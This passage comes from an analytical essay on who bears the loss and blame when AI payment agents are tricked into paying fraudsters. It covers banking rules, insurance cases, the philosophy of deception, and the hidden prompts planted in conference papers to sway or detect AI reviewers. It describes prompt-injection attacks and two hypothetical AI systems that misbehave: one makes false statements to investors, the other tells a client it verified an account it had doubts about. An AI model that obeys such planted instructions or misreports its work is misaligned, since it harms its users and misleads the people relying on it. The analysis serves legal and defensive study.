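The Commission imagines a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements sell more investments, and starts making them. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. Nobody at the company read the messages, so it is hard to show that the company knew they were false. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which is also difficult if the system had been carefully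 tested and the risk seemed remote. Perhaps nobody would be criminally liable. The Commission does not assume that every such gap needs filling, and it proposes no reforms, though it raises the possibility of one day giving AI systems some form of legal personality.

### A doubt in the log

Suppose the forged invoice of variant C arrives with the fraudster's account number visibly printed on it. The agent compares it with last month's invoice. In a log the owner has never opened, the agent records that the bank details have changed, that this could be a sign of fraud, that the name and amount match an order, and that it will go ahead. It pays two seconds later.

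If the court treats the agent like a human clerk, the business has notice under section 5.03 that the details had changed, and perhaps reason to know that the invoice was forged. The adverse-interest exception does not apply, because the agent was trying to pay the supplier. This notice need not defeat a claim against the fraudster. People can doubt a lie and still be deceived by it, as the insurer's success in *Zurich* shows, so the business can accept that its agent's doubt counts as its own and still rely on the agent's mistake to show that it was deceived. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the log is only a record that nobody at the business had read. The business then knew nothing about the change, but it also loses the simplest way of showing that it was deceived.

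Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, the business did not know either, because no programmer or owner had this invoice in mind. The answer would change if the owner had seen similar entries before and left the agent running. On Mance's approach, a reasonable person who had read what the agent read would have been suspicious, but could not have been sure of fraud.

Under Chopra and White's conditions, only part of the log entry counts as knowledge. The agent knew that the bank details had changed, since this was true and it had just compared the two invoices. It only suspected that the invoice was forged. A bank or a maker could therefore say that the business knew about the change, but not that it knew about the fraud.

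A "should have known" standard depends on the owner's opportunity to act. Nobody can read a log entry and stop a payment in two seconds, so this entry alone is weak evidence that the owner should have known. If the log had contained a dozen such entries over three months, the owner should probably have known that the agent was paying despite its own warnings.

For the Law Commission, the log matters only as evidence of what some person knew, and here nobody knew anything. That seems fair to a business that has lost its own money, but less fair if a bookkeeping firm runs the agent, and the agent records its doubt but tells the client that it has verified the account. If a clerk at the firm had written the same note and sent the same message, the client could sue the firm for deceit, much as the buyer of the false Vermeer could sue Isabella. With an AI agent, the client would have to show that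 a person at the firm knew the agent was giving such assurances without checking them, and did not care whether they were true.

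## Did the principal authorise a payment the agent was tricked into?

The business is more likely to recover its £900 from its bank than from a fraudster it cannot find. Whether the bank has to refund the money depends mainly on whether the business authorised the payment. British and American lawmakers wrote their payment rules assuming that a person decides whom to pay, and the rules give no clear answer when an AI agent decides.

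### Consent in advance

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. If the payer did not consent, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day.

The payer can consent in advance, so the bank will argue that the business did so when it told its agent to pay invoices below £1,000. RUSI points out that permission to settle an invoice is not necessarily permission to pay whatever account is given in a hidden instruction. An owner who lets an agent pay existing suppliers using verified bank details has given it much less authority than one who lets it choose the recipients. The rules do not specify which of these a customer consents to by setting up an agent.

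The bank can argue from apparent authority that it never saw any such limit. It received an order through the agreed procedure, with the right credentials, and could not know what the owner had typed into an AI product. The Regulations help the business somewhat, because a record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. But a customer who breaks the bank's security terms deliberately or through gross negligence bears the whole loss, even if the payment was unauthorised. An owner who gave the agent a password the bank had told him not to share could lose on that ground alone.

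In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The Supreme Court held that the bank had to carry out her instructions because she had really authorised the payments, even though she had been deceived. A clerk who pays a forged invoice likewise gives the bank a real instruction, since deciding which account to pay is part of the clerk's job.

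The payment in variant C, the forged invoice, was probably authorised, because the agent was told to find the account number on the invoice and did so. The same is probably true of variant B, the fake directory, if the owner let the agent look up account numbers. In variant A, the business has a better argument that the payment was unauthorised, because the agent stopped following the owner's instruction and followed a stranger's.

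### Deceiving "a consumer"

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. The scheme covers very small businesses and charities as well as individuals. It pays up to £85,000 per claim, and the customer's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost equally. A bank can deduct up to £100, so the business should get back at least £800. A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, but not for ordinary carelessness.

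Reimbursement for authorised push payment (APP) fraud requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending the money. A very small business counts as a consumer under this rule, but nobody at the business read the invoice. RUSI concludes that the payment could count as authorised, and so not be refundable under the 2017 Regulations, yet be "not sufficiently human-led to qualify for APP-fraud reimbursement".

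If a business claims that it didn't authorise a payment and that it was deceived into making it, a bank can consistently reject both claims by relying only on the owner. He consented when he set up the agent, and nobody deceived him then or later. The bank seems to contradict itself if it instead attributes the agent's decision to the business to show consent, but refuses to attribute the agent's mistake to the business when the business tries to show deception.

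The business's best reply is that the scheme already covers organisations, and a fraudster can deceive an organisation only through someone or something that acts for it. If a shop assistant had paid the forged invoice, a bank could hardly refuse the claim because the shop's owner had not read the invoice. The word "manipulate" also fits the hidden order in variant A. But the definition requires the fraudster to manipulate the consumer, so the business would have to persuade the bank or the Financial Ombudsman Service that its agent counts as part of the business.

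British banks also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before most transfers. If the agent entered the supplier's name, this check would probably have produced a warning. Ignoring a warning can count towards gross negligence, but software cannot be negligent in law, so the ombudsman would have to consider what the owner did, such as whether he had told the agent to stop if it received a warning.

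### American consumer accounts

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rules under it, Regulation E, protect only accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. Suppose a woman's agent pays $900 from such an account to a fraudster posing as her plumber. If the transfer was unauthorised and she reports it promptly, she will lose at most $50.

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave her card or login to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Backbase's *AI in banking* gives the example of a customer who hands someone a payment card to buy a sandwich, and that person buys a Tesla. The customer cannot get the money back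 from the bank.

According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from an American banking trade group, consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes in the same way. But the official interpretation of the exclusion mentions only people, such as relatives and co-workers, as 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report, notes. Regulation E also defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which leaves at least three ways to describe the $900 payment:

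- The agent is the woman's tool, so she initiated the transfer herself and the bank owes her nothing.
- The company that runs the agent is a person to whom she gave access, so she is liable until she tells the bank to stop.
- The fraudster initiated the transfer by taking over her tool. She never gave him access, so the bank must refund her.

The third description fits variant A best, because the fraudster replaced her instruction with his own. Variant C looks more like an ordinary scam, in which the victim sends the money herself. Regulation E generally gives such victims no refund, even when no software is involved.

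### American business accounts

A business in the United States would have to rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on bank transfers that the states have adopted. Under it, a payment order binds a business that authorised the order or is responsible for it under agency law. Even an unauthorised order can bind the business if the business agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

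The business can still avoid liability for an unauthorised order if it proves that the order did not come from anyone it entrusted with its payments, or from anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained its security details from a source the business controlled. This rule helps if the breach happened at the bank, but it is unlikely to help a business whose own agent sent the order with valid credentials.

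Banks also write their contracts with these rules in mind. Under Citi's online user agreement (2026), customers accept that the bank's security procedures are commercially reasonable and are "not intended to detect errors in the content of your instructions". Business customers also accept responsibility when employees or outsiders use their credentials without authority.

The business also cannot count on the recipient's bank to notice that the name and account number do not match. In *Studco v 1st Advantage* (2025), a manufacturer sent about $559,000 to a stranger's account at a credit union after receiving an email that appeared to give a supplier's new bank details. The credit union's software flagged the mismatched names, but it produced so many warnings that staff did not routinely read them. A federal appeals court held that the credit union could rely on the account number unless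 it actually knew about the mismatch, and that the unread warning did not give it that knowledge.

### The banks' terms on AI agents

In November 2026, Citi added a section to its agreement that advises customers not to use third-party AI agents. If a customer gives one access to an account anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as "authorized by You", even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or goes beyond them. If the customer's credentials leak from the agent, Citi also treats whatever a stranger does with them as authorised. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

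송, relying on the American press, reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed customers the same week to warn that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that the banks will not reverse payments made by such assistants, even mistaken ones. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is less definite, stating that since 24 November the bank "may" treat a request from a third-party AI tool as the customer's own.

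For an agent's own mistakes, these terms add little to what banks require of customers who delegate to people. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated every transaction by a customer's human delegate as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend".

Citi's rule on leaked credentials goes further and may not bind consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive their rights, so a bank cannot make a transfer authorised just by calling it authorised in a contract. If a thief obtains a customer's password from a careless AI company, he has no actual authority from her, and she did not choose to give him access. Citi would have to argue that she accepted the risk of theft when she gave the company her password. According to 송, no court or regulator appears to have tested such terms.

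The banks argue that they should not have to insure software they did not choose and cannot inspect. A panel covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer allowed it to spend. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it works out who is liable for their payments, and that it wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

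Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to Albu, banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Citi's exemption for its own tools has a reasonable explanation, since Citi can test and control them, but it also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's tools to a competitor's.

The argument for protecting consumers is that they know even less about these risks than the banks do. A customer cannot examine a model for weaknesses or negotiate a bank's terms, and may have to give an agent access to a whole account so it can buy one item. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney on the panel thought AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule would not clearly cover variant C, where the agent may have followed its instructions exactly and still paid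 a fraudster.

American regulators have offered little guidance. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association found that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued nothing specific on AI agents in consumer payments. Federal banking agencies left such agents out of their guidance for the rest of the year, while state attorneys general asked Congress to address them (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair.

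### Records of what the customer allowed

Card networks and technology companies are trying to give banks better evidence of a customer's instructions. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents pay by card. It gives each agent a token to use in place of the card number, so the network can tell that an agent made the purchase and which one. Visa's scheme lets customers set spending limits and conditions, and shares purchase information with Visa to help resolve disputes.

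Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Mastercard and American Express support, keeps a more detailed record. In the version Google launched in September 2025, a customer who is present signs a digital record of the goods, the seller and the price. A customer who will be absent signs her conditions in advance, such as what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. The signatures make the record hard to alter.

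Such a record would settle some disputes about authority. If the owner had signed an instruction to pay one supplier at one account number, any other payment would exceed it. But a signed instruction to pay all invoices below £1,000 would help the bank, because the fraudulent payment falls within it. The record cannot show whether the agent was deceived. In variant B, it could accurately record the owner's instruction and the payment but omit the false directory entry.

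These schemes were built mainly for shopping by card, but most British businesses pay invoices by bank transfer. A card payment would give the customer other ways to dispute the charge, for example if the goods never arrived.

### When an employee pays an impostor

Courts have more experience with employees who pay impostors. In *Beau Townsend Ford v Don Hinds Ford* (2018), an Indiana car dealer agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from a dealer in Ohio for about $736,000. A hacker got into the email account of the seller's sales manager and sent the buyer instructions to pay an account in Texas. The buyer sent the money and collected the cars, but the seller received none of the money.

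The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer had failed to take ordinary care and so helped the hacker succeed. If both had, the court would divide the loss between them according to their fault. The seller might have protected its email account badly, and the buyer might have been careless not to call before sending so much money to a new account.

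This approach works well for AI agents because it does not depend on whether anyone believed the false message. A court would look at how carefully people set up the agent and protected the supplier's email. If the fraudster in variant A copied the invoice from the supplier's hacked mailbox, an American court might make the supplier bear part of the £900 loss. An English court would have less freedom to do this, because a debt is normally either paid or still owed.

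But the decision concerned a buyer and a seller, and neither was a bank. Article 4A restricts negligence claims against banks so that they can process large numbers of transfers quickly and cheaply. In *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth* (2014), a company that had lost $440,000 to hackers could not recover the money from its bank, partly because the company had declined a procedure that required a second employee to approve each transfer. A business that turns off human approval for its agent could face the same argument.

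### Insurance against computer fraud

Insurers and their customers have argued for years about whether a payment by a tricked employee is "computer fraud". In *Medidata v Federal Insurance* (2018), an employee sent almost $4.8 million to fraudsters after getting emails that seemed to come from the company's president. The policy covered the fraudulent entry or alteration of data in Medidata's computers. The federal appeals court in New York held that the policy covered the loss, because the fraudsters had used code to make the email system display a false sender. It also held that the employee's decision to pay did not break the connection between the fraud and the loss.

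The federal appeals court in New Orleans had reached the opposite result in *Apache v Great American Insurance* (2016). A caller posing as a supplier asked Apache, an oil company, to change the supplier's bank details, and an accomplice followed up with an email and a letter on fake letterhead. Apache called the number on the letter to check, then started paying the supplier's genuine invoices into the fraudsters' account. The court thought the email was only incidental to the fraud, and that covering any fraud that involved an email would turn computer fraud insurance into insurance against fraud in general.

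A principal whose agent is tricked has a better claim to computer fraud cover than Apache did, because no employee comes between the false data and the payment. Variant A is the clearest case for cover, since the fraudster's text interferes with how the software works. An insurer could still compare variant C to *Apache* and argue that a false invoice is an ordinary fraud that happened to arrive by email.

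The wording of the insurance policy may matter more than either decision. In *Mississippi Silicon v Axis* (2021), a manufacturer lost about $1 million to a fraudster posing as a supplier. Its computer fraud cover applied only to transfers made without its "knowledge or consent", and employees had approved these, so the manufacturer recovered just $100,000 under a separate clause for tricked employees. If an agent pays alone, nobody at the business knows about the transfer, but the insurer can argue, as a bank would, that the owner consented in advance. A clause for tricked employees may not help if it requires an employee to have relied on the false message. The business could therefore be covered by neither kind of insurance, much as it is covered by neither of the two British payment rules.

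### Changing the rules

In Britain, a small change to the reimbursement scheme would be enough. Its definition could include fraud on a person or system acting for the consumer. The business could then recover in all three variants without proving that a machine has beliefs. The exception for gross negligence would remain and apply to how the owner set up and supervised the agent. The statute behind the scheme refers more broadly to payments made after "fraud or dishonesty", so the regulator could probably make this change without a new Act of Parliament.

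Banks would object that they were paying for defects in other companies' products, and they might block agents altogether. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), large American banks already let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. The two banks now share the cost. A fairer scheme might divide it between the banks and the agent's maker, but that would probably need legislation because payment regulators do not supervise most AI companies.

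The same change would go too far under Regulation E as it stands. A consumer usually gets no refund if a fraudster tricks her into sending money, so it would be odd to refund her if he tricked her agent with the same forged bill. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which interprets the regulation, could make a narrower change by treating a transfer as the fraudster's own if he took control of the consumer's software. That would cover variant A and leave variant C to any wider reform of scam rules.

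Under existing rules, an American business can reduce its risk by giving its bank written restrictions on which payment orders to accept. Article 4A generally requires a bank that wants to hold a customer to an unauthorised order to show that it followed those restrictions. The business could ask the bank to pay only accounts on an approved list, and to add an account only after a named employee confirms it. If the bank agreed and then paid the fraudster's account anyway, the business would have a strong claim to its money back, however the agent had been tricked into sending the order.

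## Who is morally to blame?

A bank that refunds the £900 may have done nothing wrong, and the fraudster is just as much to blame even if the business gets its money back. Blame depends on what people did, what they knew and what they should have known. It also depends on why deceiving someone is wrong, which is harder to explain when the lie was told only to software.

### Lying through a machine

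James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deceiving requires success, so a lie that nobody believes deceives nobody, though it is still a lie. Lying requires a statement and an addressee whom the liar takes to be a person who can understand it. People can deceive without either, for example with a packed suitcase, a police uniform or a command. The bare order in variant A is therefore not a lie on this definition, though it might deceive somebody.

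Mahon writes that nobody can lie to a robot, but a person can lie to other people through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. This seems to favour the view that lying to the agent is lying to its principal. But on the same definition, a liar must intend the person he is addressing to believe the statement, and the invoice fraudster may not intend the owner to believe the invoice, because he would prefer that the owner never think about it.

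The definition does not explain why deception is wrong. Some philosophers point to the harm it does and others to the trust it destroys. Followers of Immanuel Kant argue that a deceiver uses people for a purpose they cannot accept or refuse, because they do not know what it is.

### How the principal is wronged

One account of the wrong to the owner stays close to the traditional definition. The fraudster lies to the agent, the agent reports that it has paid the supplier, and the owner believes the report. On this account, the agent has passed on the lie as an honest messenger might.

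On a second account, the owner has handed the agent the decision of whom to pay, and the fraudster makes that decision serve the fraudster instead. The owner need not believe anything about the invoice. Suppose someone uses a piece of meat to lure a blind man's guide dog into leading him the wrong way. The man relied on the dog to choose his path, and a stranger chose it instead, so it hardly matters what the dog believes or whether the man ever finds out.

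The two accounts give different answers if the owner never learns of the payment. Suppose he sells the business a month later without looking at its books, and the supplier forgets to chase the debt. On the first account nobody has deceived him, because he never formed a belief about this invoice. He did believe in a general way that his agent paid the right people, but the fraudster made that belief false without having given it to him. A thief who takes a car at night also makes the owner's belief about where it is parked false, but we would not say the thief had deceived the owner.

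Some philosophers have widened the definition of deception to include keeping someone from learning the truth. Mahon seems right to answer that this leaves a person ignorant rather than mistaken. On the first account, the owner who never finds out is therefore only the victim of a theft, while on the second, the fraudster wronged him as soon as the agent paid.

The second account explains more, but it may cover too much. Someone who bends the pointer on a shop's scales also turns the owner's equipment against him, but that is sabotage rather than deception. Mahon discusses a refinement that helps here, under which a deceiver must work by supplying evidence. If Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain, he has not deceived Ben, but if he writes a book that persuades Ben, he has. The fake directory and the forged invoice are false evidence, and they mislead the agent in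 roughly the way they would mislead a clerk. The hidden order in variant A is closer to the brain operation, so "manipulation" is a better word for it, though it wrongs the owner just as much.

The fraudster is almost equally guilty in all three variants, because he wants the same money and is just as dishonest about getting it. The first account still matters when the owner does read the agent's report. If the owner then assures the supplier that the bill is settled, the fraudster has also made him say something false to someone who trusts him.

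### The careless owner

The owner let an agent spend up to £1,000 at a time and perhaps never read the maker's warnings. He did not know that the agent would pay a fraudster. Ignorance is usually an excuse, but not if the person is to blame for being ignorant.

Holly Smith examined this problem in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her best-known example, a doctor gives a baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight, unaware of the danger because he has not read a recent medical journal article. Smith separates the earlier failure to find out, which she calls the "benighting act", from the later act that does the harm. If the doctor is to blame for the first, it is unclear whether he is also to blame for the second, which he did in good faith. Another doctor who skipped the same journal but never met a patient for whom it mattered would be equally careless but luckier.

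The owner of an AI agent may do nothing when it makes a payment, and may even be asleep. Nearly all of his blame must therefore be for what he did earlier, such as ignoring a warning or switching off an alert. But thousands of other owners have done the same and lost nothing.

Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that a person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is his fault. It is his fault only if he earlier neglected a duty to inform himself, and he is to blame for that neglect only if he knew he was neglecting a duty or was to blame for not knowing. Any blame must therefore trace back to a moment when he knowingly did what he believed he should not. Rosen thought such moments hard to identify, and concluded that we should seldom be confident in blaming anyone who acted from ignorance.

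In the invoice case, this means looking for a moment when the owner thought "I ought to check what this thing is paying" but didn't check. Many owners will never have had that thought. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that a person can be to blame without such a moment, if he could reasonably have been expected to know better and failed to because of laziness, overconfidence or a similar vice. That is closer to how people ordinarily judge negligence. An owner who clicks through four warnings because they bore him deserves some blame, even if he never admitted to himself that he should read them.

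What he is to blame for also depends on whose money he risked. An owner who risks his own £900 is mainly imprudent, though he may owe something to a supplier who has to wait to be paid. A bookkeeping firm that takes the same risk with a client's money has let down someone who trusted it. On Rosen's view, the maker is in a worse position still, because it knows that outsiders can trick its product. If it sells the agent for making unsupervised payments without adequate protection, it can argue that the risk was worth taking, but not that it was unaware of the danger.

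None of this makes the fraudster less guilty. Blame is not divided among people the way a financial loss is. If the maker pays £300 of the loss, the business bears only £600, but two people who plan a robbery together do not each deserve half the blame that one robber would. A burglar who finds a door unlocked has made the same choice as one who finds it locked, and may have picked the house because it looked easy. The owner's conduct would reduce the fraudster's guilt only if it changed what the fraudster was doing, as agreeing to the payment would but carelessness does not.

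### Whether the agent can be blamed

People who blame a clerk for paying a forged invoice assume that he could have taken more care and can see why he should have. They also expect blame to affect him, through shame or the fear of losing his job. It is doubtful whether any of this applies to a language model. It can output an apology, but that shows little about whether it understands or regrets anything. Even if an agent could deserve blame, being deceived would normally excuse it, just as it excuses a clerk who mistakes an excellent forgery for a real invoice.

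Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of the harm done by machines that learn. On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. When a machine learns from experience, its maker and user can no longer predict its behaviour, so blaming them would be unjust, and blaming the machine would be pointless.

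The simplest reply is that people can control whether they use an unpredictable machine. A man who lets a badly trained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he can be to blame for the bite. The owner of an AI agent that makes payments likewise can't predict which forgery will fool it, but can foresee that some forgery might. This reply is weaker when everyone has taken sensible precautions and the harm is of a kind nobody expected.

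Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) suggests that society may sometimes want to hold the agent itself responsible, much as the law holds companies liable and restrains dangerous animals. The proposal concerns agents that have adapted to one user for so long that nobody can tell whether design or experience produced their behaviour. An owner might have to insure such an agent before letting it speak in public. This could be useful, but it would work mainly by making the owner pay for the insurance, so it would do more to compensate people who are harmed than to settle who is to blame.

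Matthias was worried about harm that nobody intended. In the invoice cases somebody did intend it, so at least one person always deserves blame. But a smaller gap can remain. In a 2021 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished having nobody to blame from having nobody who can explain what happened. Even after the police have caught the fraudster, the owner may want to know why his agent accepted a new account number from a stranger, and it is possible that nobody at the business or the agent's maker can tell him.

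### False context in Claude's constitution

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It notes that Claude usually cannot check what people say about themselves or their reasons. It argues that users, and businesses running Claude, take on some of the responsibility for any resulting harm when they give false context to get help. It also holds that Claude has acted reasonably if it did its best with a sensible reading of what it was told, even if the information later turns out to be false.

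The same idea appears in Askell and colleagues' list of factors that affect how heavily Claude should weigh a possible harm. One factor is how responsible Claude would be for it, "e.g., if Claude was deceived into causing harm". They also hold that people are more culpable for harm they do on their own initiative than for harm they do on instructions. In their example, a financial adviser who moves a client's funds into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does so because the client told him to.

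This is sound as a principle about excuses. If a pharmacist fills a perfectly forged prescription, we judge her by what she could have known at the counter, and we blame the forger for what happens next. The principle also seems to apply more strongly to the invoice fraudster than to the users and businesses the passage mentions, because they are entitled to give Claude instructions and he is a stranger with no such right.

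But the passage excuses only sensible interpretations, so most of the argument will be about what is sensible. To decide, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining a thousand different people sending Claude the same message, because so many people send it similar messages that its responses are "more like policies than individual choices". Suppose a thousand businesses each receive an emailed invoice with new bank details, and 50 of the invoices are forged. A clerk who sees one forged invoice and pays it may have made an understandable mistake. A model that pays all thousand has in effect adopted a policy of paying 50 forged invoices, when it could have asked each business's owner to check. The clerk's excuse may therefore not be good enough for the model, or for the people who trained it.

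If a model cannot be responsible for anything, the responsibility that shifts to the liar must have belonged to Anthropic or to the business using the model, not to Claude. The passage then lets a company present its own excuse as its product's. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, makes the related objection that the document encourages readers to see Claude as having a person's moral character, and that this affects how people allocate responsibility. Askell and colleagues do, however, call Anthropic "ultimately responsible for Claude". The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* regards the document as a training tool and not as a source of legal liability, so a court would be unlikely to treat the passage as a defence.

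Anthropic also tells Claude that it need not act as if it were the last line of defence, since Anthropic and the businesses using Claude can have their own safeguards. This advice is reasonable for a chatbot deciding whether to answer a question about household chemicals. It is less reassuring when an agent pays an invoice within seconds and its owner has assumed that the agent was the safeguard.

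### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

In 2025 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had to decide whether someone can be guilty of tricking an AI that nobody should have been using. ICML chooses papers by peer review, in which other researchers read each submission and recommend accepting or rejecting it. That year it forbade reviewers from using language models to write their reviews, but some authors still hid instructions in their papers for any language model to review them favourably.

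ICML's *Publication Ethics* treats this as scientific misconduct if the author meant to obtain a favourable review. The organisers reasoned that the ban on AI reviews "does not excuse the attempted subversion". They compared it to bribery, where an author who offers a reviewer money is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it.

The comparison shows why one person's breach does not cancel another's. The author wrote the hidden text in the hope of profiting from a reviewer who broke the rule against AI reviews, not to enforce the rule. Besides the reviewer, he was trying to wrong the conference, which wanted an honest opinion, and the other authors competing for the same places. A lazy reviewer cannot give up the conference's or the other authors' claims to a fair process.

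The analogy is too harsh on the reviewer in one respect. Someone who takes a bribe knows it, but a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot doesn't know that the paper contains instructions. He has broken the rules, but he is also a victim of the author's trick, since he may submit the chatbot's praise believing it is unbiased. He is much like the careless owner, and the author is like the fraudster.

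An author could object that he only wanted to expose reviewers who were cheating. The wording of the hidden text would usually show whether to believe him. Asking for a strange phrase in the review would expose the reviewer, while asking for praise would help the author without revealing the cheating.

ICML's penalties were milder than its judgment of the practice. The organisers learned of it only after accepting papers, and a preliminary search found a handful of cases among them. The conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, so the organisers did not reject the papers. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board. This is consistent with the ruling, because how severely to punish something at short notice is a separate question from how wrong it is.

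### When it is permissible to mislead an agent

The following year, ICML's organisers hid instructions in submitted papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that they had assigned each reviewer to a policy that allowed some use of language models or to one that allowed none. Nobody who strongly preferred the first policy was assigned to the second. For each paper, the organisers then drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added text, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases was strong evidence that the reviewer had used a model.

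The organisers caught 795 reviews written with language models, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use them. They checked every case by hand. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with papers of their own, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a result. The method misses anyone who finds the hidden text or rewrites the model's answer. Models also sometimes failed to follow the hidden instructions, though most followed them more than 80% of the time in tests.

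ICML had condemned authors for using the same trick, but its 2025 statement had already said that hidden prompts were acceptable for detecting AI reviews. The organisers were protecting a process they were responsible for, which the authors had been trying to corrupt. The reviewers had accepted the rule, and those who kept it lost nothing, because someone reading a paper without a chatbot has no reason to obey text he cannot see.

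It is less clear that the reviewers had agreed to be tested, because they could accept the rule without accepting a trap to enforce it. The method was, however, public knowledge for most of the review period. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used a similar method in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who thinks a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of copied reviews.

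Anyone who plants a trap in somebody else's work has to make sure that the innocent person does not take the blame. Auer converted a paper into a Word document, which made the hidden text visible, and he at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers.

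Testing is easier to justify when the agent's principal has agreed to it. Askell and colleagues define deception as trying to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. A bank that hires a security firm to fool its assistant has consented. If deception is wrong because it turns someone's delegated judgement against them, the test is not wrong either, since the bank wants to learn how its assistant fails. The bank's consent does not cover its customers, so the testers should not put a real customer's money or data at risk without asking. Matthew Elliott called the hidden text in his Connecticut court filing an audit, but the court had not asked for one.

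A website owner who wants to keep agents out has a harder case to make, since the agent's principal has not agreed to anything. But a notice telling agents to leave is an honest instruction about the owner's own property, like a "no entry" sign, even if only software can read it.

Giving an agent false information can harm the person who sent it. If a shop tells every suspected agent that its goods are out of stock, it avoids some unwanted traffic, but a customer who sent an agent to buy medicine may go without it. The shop could have openly refused to serve the agent, which would have let the customer come in person. Deception is easier to defend if the agent's maker disguises the agent so that honest refusals do not work. Even then, the site owner should choose the least harmful deception available. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began sending crawlers that ignored "no crawling"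 requests into a maze of AI-generated pages. It filled the pages with true but irrelevant facts to slow the crawlers down without spreading falsehoods.

Even a site owner who is entitled to turn an agent away has no right to take control of it. Hidden text that makes the agent delete its user's files or pay a "fee" harms the user, who may not even know which sites the agent visited.

### How people divide the blame

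Askell and colleagues write that "most people would agree" that responsibility shifts to the person who supplied false context. Psychologists could test this claim, but experiments on blame for harm involving AI have so far tested other things.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies of 50 to 160 people each. Participants read about a user and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, and rated how much each was to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the first study, with 50 people, the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack. Participants gave the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. In the second, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 87 and the AI 47.

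A third study reversed the roles, with an AI ordering a man to hack the accounts. Participants gave him 87 for obeying, far more than they had given an AI that obeyed the same order. They seem to have thought that a person is free to refuse in a way that software is not. The result for the AI that obeyed is the closest to variant A, where the agent also carries out someone else's order, and it suggests that people would mostly blame the fraudster. But that AI obeyed its own user, who gave the order openly, and participants might judge an agent more harshly for obeying a stranger.

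In their fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants blamed the user less than before, but their view of the AI hardly changed. Each party had a separate scale, so participants could have blamed the developer without blaming the user less. Meier, Wylie and Laham found a similar pattern in *Who's to Blame?*, where blaming one party lowered the blame for the other, whether that other party was a human or a machine. If people judge cases of deceived agents the same way, evidence of a developer's carelessness could make the fraudster look less guilty than he is.

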